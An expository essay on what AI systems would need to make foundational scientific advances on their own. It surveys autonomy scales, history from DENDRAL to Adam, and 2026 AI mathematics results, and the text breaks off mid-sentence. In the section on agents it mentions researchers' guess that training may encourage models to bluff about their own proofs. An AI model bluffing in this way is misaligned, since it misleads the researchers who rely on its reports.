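# What AI systems would need to make foundational scientific advances on their own and to be trusted as research colleagues

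## What it means for an AI system to make a scientific advance on its own

An AI system makes a scientific advance on its own when it produces both the central idea of a new result and the argument for it. Such a result is an *independent result*, even if people posed the question or supplied the equipment. Much of the AI that scientists use every day does not produce independent results. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and its database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. But people chose that problem, gathered the training data and decided what would count as a good prediction. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a program that predicts well is still a tool if someone else frames the problem.

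A *foundational advance* is a result that changes a field's concepts, methods or open questions, rather than adding one more answer within it. How independently a system works does not determine how important the result is. A system could prove a theorem that interests no one without any help, and a chemist could overturn a theory using a program that only fits curves.

### The stages of research

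Research on almost any subject involves five kinds of work: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis or concept that might answer it, working it out (through a proof, a calculation, or the design of an experiment), testing it, and explaining the result so that other people can see why it holds and what to do with it. Few projects go through these in order, since researchers often choose a different question after a test fails.

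*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the research process into four stages, from observation and hypothesis to synthesis and validation, and has the human scientist set the system's goals. The choice of question therefore falls outside the cycle. This fairly describes how people mostly run these systems, but it means "the entire cycle" is less complete than it sounds.

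An AI system can work independently at one stage of research and depend on people at another. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that divided the work in opposite ways between people and Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. One paper is about eigenweights, which are constants in a formula of arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had calculated some examples but did not know how to find them all in closed form. They gave the question to Aletheia, which found a general method and worked it out, using tools from algebraic combinatorics that the mathematicians did not know. A person wrote the final paper, on the principle that an author must answer for a paper's contents and only people can do so.

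The other paper concerns inequalities about particles that repel their neighbours. Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and the two human authors turned it into a rigorous proof. In places they kept only the system's statements and found their own proofs. In a case like this, whether "the AI did it" depends on which stage of the work is meant.

### Levels of autonomy and significance

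Feng and colleagues also propose a scale for such results, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It has two axes, one for how much of the mathematics the AI contributed and one for how much the result matters.

The autonomy axis has three levels. The differences show in a hypothetical case where a mathematician wants to know how many equal coins fit on a tray of a given shape.

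- **H (primarily human).** She finds the proof herself. A model looks up earlier papers and does a routine calculation that she could have done.
- **C (collaboration).** She sees how to reduce the problem to one awkward inequality, and the model finds a way to prove it. Both contributions are essential.
- **A (essentially autonomous).** She types in the question and the model returns a complete proof, in which she corrects a few small slips.

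If talking to a model prompts a researcher to come up with the key idea herself, the result still counts as Level H. A result can count as Level A even if she posed the question, since Feng and colleagues give the eigenweights paper that grade. Level A thus covers the middle of the research process, and someone other than the AI may have chosen the question.

The significance axis has five levels, and the same trays and coins can illustrate them.

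| Level | Criterion of Feng and colleagues | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | Fit for a contest or a doctoral exercise | A proof that eight coins cannot fit on a certain tray, because their total area is too large |
| 1: minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a research paper | A slightly better estimate for long trays, from tightening a known argument |
| 2: publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing | A proof that one pattern is the tightest for a whole family of trays |
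| 3: major advance | Published in one of the five leading general journals of mathematics | The densest packing of balls in a dimension where specialists had failed for decades |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance | A method that settles the packing question in every dimension and changes how geometers work |

By this measure, the eigenweights paper is an A2. Aletheia's autonomous solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős are A0, except for one A1. Feng and colleagues put none of their results above Level 2, and they warn that this level is very wide, covering most papers that professional mathematicians write. Their grades date from March 2026, before the machine-checked proofs of famous open problems later that year.

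The scale is useful because it distinguishes autonomy from importance, but a result can reach the top of the scale whether or not it gives the field new concepts. The upper levels measure how highly mathematicians prize a result. For Level 4, Feng and colleagues suggest the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture as examples, and both settled questions that others had stated long before.

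King's scale runs from 0 to 5 and covers all of science. It also separates autonomy from significance, so a Level 5 system might produce trivial or wrong work. It is stricter about where questions come from. A Level 3 system runs its own experiments to answer a question that people have set. A Level 4 system forms subsidiary questions within a broad domain, and only a Level 5 system identifies important problems and creates new concepts unaided. The scale fits mathematics awkwardly because its middle levels describe laboratory work. Still, a system that only answers a question someone typed in falls well short of Level 4, even when Feng and colleagues rate its answer A.

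### Answers, methods and frameworks

Scientific results come in at least three kinds. An *answer* settles a question someone had already posed, such as which gene encodes a certain enzyme. A *new method or concept*, such as calculus, is something other researchers can use on their own questions. A *new framework* changes what a field counts as a question and what it accepts as a solution, as special relativity did.

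A new framework is foundational by definition. A method or concept becomes foundational once enough people work differently because of it. An answer usually isn't foundational unless it brings a method or concept with it. People disagree about this exception, and two older bodies of thought explain why.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, divided science into normal and revolutionary phases in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In normal science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, researchers share a *paradigm*, a body of theories, instruments and standards, and solve puzzles within it, expecting each puzzle to have a solution and the methods to be familiar. Results that do not fit are *anomalies*, which researchers ignore or explain away for as long as they can. If serious anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence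 in the paradigm, and a revolution may replace it. Kuhn held that no rules settle how much a given puzzle matters, so nothing compels scientists to abandon a paradigm at any particular moment. On a strict reading of this division, even a celebrated proof is normal science. But Kuhn also used "paradigm" in a narrower sense, for a single solution so impressive that others model their work on it. Such a solution suggests new puzzles, shows how to attack them and sets the standard for solving them. It can therefore found a line of research, though nobody can be sure that it has until the later work exists.

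People who apply Kuhn to AI draw opposite conclusions from him. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI can make a revolutionary leap, and proposes a test: give a system all the scientific data available up to 1905 and see whether it discovers special relativity. The worry is that machines optimised to work inside existing frameworks will produce a flood of incremental results. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) answers that people could build systems to challenge those frameworks, for instance by looking for patterns among a theory's failures or developing rival theories from different axioms. This is a design proposal, and it won't count against the worry until there is a working system. The distinction between working inside a framework and challenging it also matters for teamwork. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026) links solving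 puzzles to reliable execution and weighing anomalies to preserving disagreement, so a system that is an excellent partner for solving puzzles might be a poor one for weighing anomalies.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three forms. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity searches a space of possibilities whose rules people already accept. *Transformational* creativity changes one of those rules, which makes new ideas possible. In Boden's example, chemists assumed that every organic molecule was a string of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene, until Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that constraint and opened up aromatic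 chemistry. Boden gives two reasons for caution about equating "foundational" with "transformational". First, any change of rule, however small, permits something new, so a person has to judge whether the change was superficial or deep. Second, nearly all the work of great scientists is exploratory, including most of what Crick and Watson did.

Boden thought in 2009 that combinational creativity would be the hardest form for computers, because programs lacked the everyday knowledge people use to judge which combinations are worth having. Language models now supply some of that knowledge. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* tested 35 of them on unrelated pairs, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and found them 10 to 16 percentage points better, on average, at discovering associations and analogies than at blending the two things into one. For scientific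 ideas, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) suggests that only methods that challenge established assumptions might achieve transformational creativity. It classifies methods by how they work, which is weaker evidence than the ideas themselves would be.

### How developers build present models

The systems in question are mostly *large language models*, neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers make them in steps. In *pretraining*, the network reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. Training adjusts the numbers to make this quantity small:

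$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $p$ is the probability the network assigned to it. Predicting a page of chemistry well requires a good deal of chemical knowledge, so the network learns facts and patterns of argument as a by-product.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, and an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt. If it tries a problem sixteen times and passes four, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.25. In one common version, training then makes each passing attempt more likely with a weight of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and each failing attempt less likely with a weight of 0.25. If all sixteen fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works best where a computer can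 check the answer and the model already succeeds sometimes. Mathematics and programming offer huge numbers of such tasks, but there is no comparable check for whether a question was worth asking.

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it plans, uses tools such as a web search or a programming language, reads the results and continues without a prompt at each step. Aletheia is an agent in which a generator writes a candidate solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser repairs them. The loop continues until the verifier approves the solution or the system reaches a preset limit. Feng and colleagues found that when a model checks a solution as a separate step, it often detects mistakes it missed while writing. They guess that training may encourage a model to bluff, or that a long chain of its own reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than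 it is.

A *verifier* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed result, such as a simulation, an experiment or a human referee. The strictest verifier in mathematics is a proof checker. In the programming language *Lean*, a mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof in enough detail for a small program to check every step, and Lean rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose and has no such guarantee. Lean's guarantee covers only the statement as typed. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 in the natural numbers as 0, so a careless user can end up with a correct proof of something nobody meant. People have to judge *statement fidelity*, which is whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

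### From early discovery programs to Adam

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. King traces them to DENDRAL, a program developed at Stanford in the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that weighs a molecule's fragments. DENDRAL searched through candidate structures using rules that chemists had supplied. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned some of those rules from examples.

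BACON, a program that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the 1970s, looked for laws in tables of numbers. It tried constants and straight lines first, and if those failed it tried ratios and products. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, a search of this kind finds Kepler's third law, that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the year's length. (Jupiter is 5.2 times as far out as the Earth and its year lasts 11.86 of ours; $5.2^3$ and $11.86^2$ are both about 141.) Boden objected that the programmers had told BACON to look for mathematical patterns, whereas the great step for Galileo and his successors was to ask whether nature had any. The same objection applies to many later systems.

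Other projects addressed different stages. Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO generated concepts and conjectures. King thinks the problem they addressed, how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify, is still unsolved. In 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by joining two sets of papers on blood viscosity that had never been connected. His work showed that the parts of a new hypothesis may already be scattered through the published literature.

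Adam, a robot that King's own group built, went further and ran the experiments. *The Automation of Science*, the team's 2009 paper, reports that Adam generated hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast and tested them with laboratory robots. It studied "orphan" enzymes, for which biologists knew the reaction but not the gene. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of known genes to infer which gene might encode each one, then deduced how a strain without that gene should grow on particular nutrients. Its robots grew the strains, and its software compared the growth curves with the prediction. This process is called a *closed-loop experiment*, and today's robot laboratories developed from it.

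Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The growth data supported 12 of them at the usual 5% significance threshold, and the team knew of no earlier evidence for those 12. Another six were already in the literature but missing from Adam's database, so they served as an accidental check on the method. For one enzyme, the team purified the proteins from three suspected genes and confirmed all three by hand.

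King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. He is not a neutral judge of his own robot, but the hand-run tests give the claim some support. Adam's independence was narrow, however. Two biologists, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, helped to build the model of yeast and designed the basic format of the experiments, according to the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*. People also supplied the question Adam answered and the vocabulary it used. The team itself called the new knowledge modest.

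Present systems are far more general, but according to King, people still usually choose the domain, the instruments, the language of hypotheses and the goal. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, is more impressed by the newest agents and thinks the human role can shrink to little more than setting the objective, prompting and supervising.

A system that made foundational advances on its own would have to do without much of this help. It would need to search well enough to solve a hard problem once someone has stated it, and its results would have to survive checking and give people some understanding of why they hold. It would also have to pick questions worth the effort, form concepts it did not learn in training and, outside mathematics, learn from experiments. Many fields would require *domain specialisation*, which means further training, data, tools or memory that fit a model to one line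 of research. A researcher who wants such a system as a colleague also needs a measured record of how often it is right on the kind of task in hand, so that they can rely on it as much as its record warrants (*calibrated trust*). The system would have to behave honestly, which includes taking care with confidential work, and a person would have to answer for the result.

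## Solving a stated problem by large-scale search

Solving an exactly stated problem is largely a matter of search. A mathematician can try to prove or refute the claim using thousands of known techniques, most of which will fail. In 2026, AI systems completed several searches on which people had spent decades, using very different amounts of computing and human help.

### The unit distance problem

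In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a large grid of whole-number points, for example, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. If the grid shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$, all those distances become 1. By using numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős reached

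$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent falls towards zero as $n$ grows, so this is only slightly faster than $n$ itself. He conjectured that nobody could do substantially better, or in symbols that the maximum is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero. The best upper limit anyone has proved, which dates from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

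In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances for infinitely many values of $n$, with a fixed $\delta > 0$. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner and says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof and a commentary by each of the nine mathematicians involved. They report that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

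Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The obvious generalisation is to replace them with the integers of a richer number system, called a *number field*, and take those inside larger and larger regions. Will Sawin, one of the nine, worked out why this fails. Every choice of field gives Erdős's old bound, so someone trying this approach would see no sign that the field matters. The model did roughly the reverse, keeping the size of the region fixed and increasing the *degree* of the field, and with it the number of dimensions of the grid.

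The integers of a suitable field of degree $2f$ yield a lattice (a regular grid) in a space with $f$ complex coordinates. Suppose the lattice contains a set $U$ of elements whose every coordinate has absolute value 1. Take all the lattice points in a bounded region, and pair each point $x$ with $x+u$ for every $u$ in $U$ such that $x+u$ is also in the region. Then keep only one coordinate of each point, which gives a point in the plane. The points for $x$ and $x+u$ are exactly one unit apart because the remaining coordinate of $u$ has absolute value 1.

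The argument works because the numbers of points and pairs both grow exponentially with $f$. If there are at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ pairs, the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power $\log B/\log A$. This exponent is greater than 1 when $B > A$, and it does not depend on $f$. With the made-up values $A=100$ and $B=110$, it is about 1.02.

To get $B$ above $A$, the set $U$ has to be large and the lattice must stay dense as the dimension rises. The model made $U$ large with prime numbers that split into many pairs of factors in the bigger field. Picking one factor from each of $s$ such pairs gives $2^s$ possible products. These fall into $h$ classes, where $h$ depends on the field, so at least $2^s/h$ of them share a class. Comparing each of these with a fixed one gives a different element of absolute value 1. To keep the lattice dense, the model used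 infinite class field towers, which are nested sequences of ever larger fields known to number theorists since the 1960s. The gain in the exponent is only about $6\times10^{-38}$ in the worked example of Alon and colleagues, though Sawin has shown that one can take $\delta = 0.014$.

Arul Shankar, who read an account of the model's reasoning, reports that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, went quickly through ideas from many branches of mathematics, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. One step in its reasoning was that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that the high degree might be a source of counterexamples instead of a nuisance. This evidence is limited because outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's output, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough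 yet*.

### What the mathematicians judged new

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, which would put the result at Level 3 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. He had at first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, which he believed would have needed a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could imagine a machine reaching by trying a great many things.

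Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the hints an expert would need. If the shortest sufficient hint is $k$ bits long and the expert then needs time $t$ to finish, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert without the hint could still try all $2^k$ possibilities. Replacing a ten-bit hint takes about a thousand trials, and replacing a forty-bit hint takes about a trillion. For the unit distance problem his hints would be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid to other number fields, and then (on Sawin's advice) to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that the total is fairly short, and much shorter than the hints behind the 2010s proof of a sister problem on distinct distances, though he calls all this wild speculation.

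The other commentators mostly agree about the ingredients but disagree about how much credit the combination deserves. Shankar thinks the paper shows that models can have and carry out original, ingenious ideas. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician." Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, but thought the model was lucky to hit a problem where experts had missed a fairly simple approach. Few people meet all four conditions that Thomas Bloom said a human discoverer would have needed: serious time on the problem, a willingness to bet against Erdős, faith in other number fields and a good knowledge of class field theory.

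Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found this counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading it. Nobody can test that, and Jacob Tsimerman's experience counts somewhat against it. He had tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He thought of using fields of increasing degree, but found them "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. He suspects that a model's advantage is that it can work on such a construction for longer without getting overwhelmed.

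Other results of this kind followed over the summer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten in August. The tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000, according to company figures quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At least one of the results built closely on recent human papers. It concerned soficity, a question about approximating infinite groups by finite ones, and a specialist told Scientific American that those papers show people had not reached a stalemate on it.

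### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ any outside force. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a *singularity*, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each worth $1 million. Its official statement has four versions. Versions A and B say that, with no outside force, smooth flows always stay smooth. Versions C and D say that flows can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. Proving any one of the four settles the problem.

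OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved both C and D. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they launched an effort on all the open ones and a few other major problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message only agents in their own group.

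The researchers gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others. Because they assigned agents to both possible answers, they didn't need to give the first of Gowers's hints, "look for a counterexample". They also set some easier problems, including the corresponding question for the Euler equations, which are the same equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a singularity in the version with no outside force, which surprised the researchers.

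That success led OpenAI to move agents off the other Millennium problems and onto Navier–Stokes, and to put the Euler solution in their prompts. OpenAI also switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. The researchers encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to gather the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had received these findings and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

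The agents produced a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT‑6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. On Navier–Stokes alone, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is an average of 13 million tokens, or roughly a hundred full-length novels, for each of 10,000 agents. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

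Pooling and stepping stones matter because the number of trials in a blind search doubles with each bit of the hint a proof needs. A twenty-bit hint takes about a million trials to find, but if someone can recognise the halfway point, two ten-bit searches take about two thousand. The Euler solution gave the agents such a halfway point. The rumour may also have helped by suggesting that an answer was within reach. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had more than a rumour, and the company denies seeing the work of the two mathematicians behind it.

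The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, getting thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a velocity that blows up and define $f$ as whatever makes the equation balance, but that force will normally blow up too. In OpenAI's solution, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous but cancel exactly enough to leave a smooth force.

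Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had come close to this with a strategy that few others were using. They added up an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution driven by a smooth force, and the sum contained a singularity. But the combined force was rough, which the Clay statement does not allow. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this work, as did a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The rival team used several companies' models to find a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Both groups appear to have succeeded in making the force smooth, so the AI systems closed the last gap, a wide one, in a programme developed by humans. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

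According to OpenAI's description of its own work, people decided which problems to attempt, how to divide the statement, when to move the agents and what to share between groups, while the agents found the argument.

### The October release

Reports differ on how many results OpenAI published on 6 October. The release contained 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can hold a main result together with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, so a figure of "over 300" problems presumably counts families. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, which left 719. Understanding AI counts 706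 "significant results" without explaining the figure, which may reflect later corrections or a different way of counting.

None of these numbers counts confirmed discoveries. When the Techno-Science article appeared, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain errors. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

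The method was far simpler than the one for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant enough. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most intensive consumer service. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told journalists nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If this is accurate, one model working for an afternoon can solve a great many open problems without elaborate coordination. But OpenAI did not release the prompts or the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat claims about solving problems in one shot with one agent as unverified until others can repeat them.

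Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give the model's success rate, because a family doesn't necessarily match one problem, and OpenAI left out an unknown number of correct answers that it thought too minor to publish.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which extends the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ to nearly all complex numbers $s$. It says that every zero of the function has real part ½, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. The zeros control how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. For example, a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion and is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays comparably small relative to the number of primes, however far one counts.

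In August an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, according to the resulting paper, which names Claude as its author. The attempt produced, as a by-product, a better figure for the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove lie where Riemann said. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than before.

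On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a generalisation to a wider family of functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day two independent groups reported full confidence in the code. His note is the main source on what he and Claude each contributed.

Alpöge's starting point was a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by counting the zeros of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated zeros as often as they repeat. If such a polynomial vanishes ten times over at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. Derivatives show how many times over a polynomial vanishes at a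 point, because they vanish there too. Whole numbers have no derivative of this kind, so carrying the argument over to them requires a substitute for the repetition.

The substitute in the new proof is a long chain of *theta lifts*, known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift replaces one repetition. Reports on the note disagree about who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding it and Claude with working out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) says Alpöge steered the work to the right setting and Claude supplied the chain itself. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions only the length. All three credit Claude with the length, which is about the square root of the size of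 the sum over primes that the proof has to bound. A sum of size one million therefore needs a chain of about a thousand lifts.

The disagreement affects how to classify the result. If Alpöge found the chain, the central idea was at least partly his and the proof is a collaboration. If Claude found it, the proof is closer to an independent result, though a human chose the setting. Alpöge credits Claude generously, writing that it "far outpaced me near the finish line." He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. A timeline in the note, which he says Claude compiled, runs from 6 October to 16 November. The human direction changed between the August failure and this success. The model may have changed too, but the announcement did not name the version of Claude, so outsiders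 cannot tell which mattered more.

A mathematician working without AI may also have proved the hypothesis. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They were still reading it in late November, according to Understanding AI. If the proof is correct, a human was able to prove the hypothesis by another route in 2026, and the case for Claude would rest more on its speed than on its being needed.

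### One model, two amounts of guidance

Two cryptography papers help show what human guidance adds, because both teams gave the same question to the same model. The question concerned *unclonable encryption*, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It aims to encrypt a message so that a thief cannot split the encrypted version into two parts that both reveal the message once the key is known. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how an MIT doctoral student, Seyoon Ragavan, and a University of California pair, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, each got a proof from GPT‑5.6 Sol Ultra that avoided both limitations. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month.

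Ragavan let the model run for two hours at a time, checking its progress and redirecting it when necessary. After several rounds he had a proof he believed and a rough draft to clean up. Ananth and Sahai instead used a system built at UCLA that helps models pursue possible solutions and criticise them, then refined and verified the output. The two papers were submitted three hours and 18 minutes apart, and both credit the model with the core ideas.

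So the model did not need a person to redirect it every two hours. It did get criticism in both cases, from Ragavan in one and from the automated system in the other, so the comparison does not show how it would have done without any. The two successes are not independent evidence, since the same model brought the same knowledge to both. The problem was also already close to being solved. Just before posting, Ananth realised that he had seen the model's first construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent, who had helped to found the field, had published essentially the same scheme with colleagues that year. The new part was the proof that it was secure in the stronger sense. Neither paper had been peer reviewed at the time of the article, though Broadbent and another specialist found the results convincing.

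### Who contributed what

| Case | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Erdős's question; the list of problems to try; checking, simplifying and a better exponent | The decision to look for a counterexample; the construction; a complete proof |
| Unclonable encryption, Ragavan | The choice of question; redirection between two-hour runs; rewriting | Core ideas, proof and rough draft |
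| Unclonable encryption, Ananth and Sahai | The choice of question; an automated system for criticising attempts; refinement and verification | Main proof ideas; a construction that turned out to be in print already |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | The Clay statement; the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa; easier problems, moving of agents, pooling of findings | The Euler solution; the Navier–Stokes proof; the Lean version |
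| October release | About 4,000 problems; selection of what to publish | The manuscripts, nearly all from one prompt each by OpenAI's account |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Stepanov's method; the choice of setting; in one account, the chain of theta lifts | The length of the chain; in another account, the chain itself; much of the final stretch |

In all of these cases, people had already stated the question precisely enough to recognise a correct answer. Most of the tools were also already in the literature, sometimes in a field that specialists in the problem seldom read. An expert, a second model or Lean checked the model's work before a result was claimed. The systems differed most from mathematicians in being able to make long attempts that would probably fail, since a mathematician has a career to think about. Litt points out that people pick a few questions out of curiosity and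 try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous results (as of May) came from running models through whole lists of problems.

The successes differed in how many agents and how much supervision they used. The unit distance proof came from one model in one attempt, while the Navier–Stokes proof came from 10,000 agents, with people reallocating them. Harder problems seem to need more of both, but we can't tell how much more because there are too few cases and the models changed too much between them.

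The failures get less publicity, as Wood complained in May when she noted that the unit distance paper doesn't mention the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company ran a model in February on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. After experts commented, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were likely correct and lost confidence in another that it had believed was correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The September effort began on every open Millennium problem, and OpenAI reported a solution to only one, though it had moved agents off the others before they had much chance of solving them.

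Gowers's measure suggests why search stops where it does. Each extra bit of surprise in a proof doubles the number of paths to try, so ten times the computing covers only about three more bits. Signs of progress partway help more, such as an easier version of the problem or a partial result that someone can check. Sawin's analysis of the unit distance problem describes a stretch without such signs, where every early attempt gives the same old bound and nothing indicates which way to go. The model got through that stretch, but a longer one would take exponentially more computing.

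Litt also doubted in May that search would do as well in fields like his own, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where well-known problems more often need a new theory than a clever argument. He said that AI had made little difference there so far, but that he expected this to change. By October, OpenAI claimed to have proved one case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in algebraic geometry. This proof was one of the few results in the release that the company did not get by its standard procedure.

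## Checking a result and understanding it

How independently a system can work depends on its verifier as well as its ideas. A system that searches through thousands of arguments will produce many that look right but aren't, and a verifier has to separate these from the correct ones. If people do all of this checking, the system cannot safely build on a result until they have checked it.

### The share of accepted results that are right

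Suppose that a share $p$ of a system's proposed results are right before any check. This is the *base rate*. The verifier accepts a share $s$ of the right results and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Out of all proposals, a fraction $ps$ are then right and accepted, and a fraction $(1-p)f$ are wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted result is right is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

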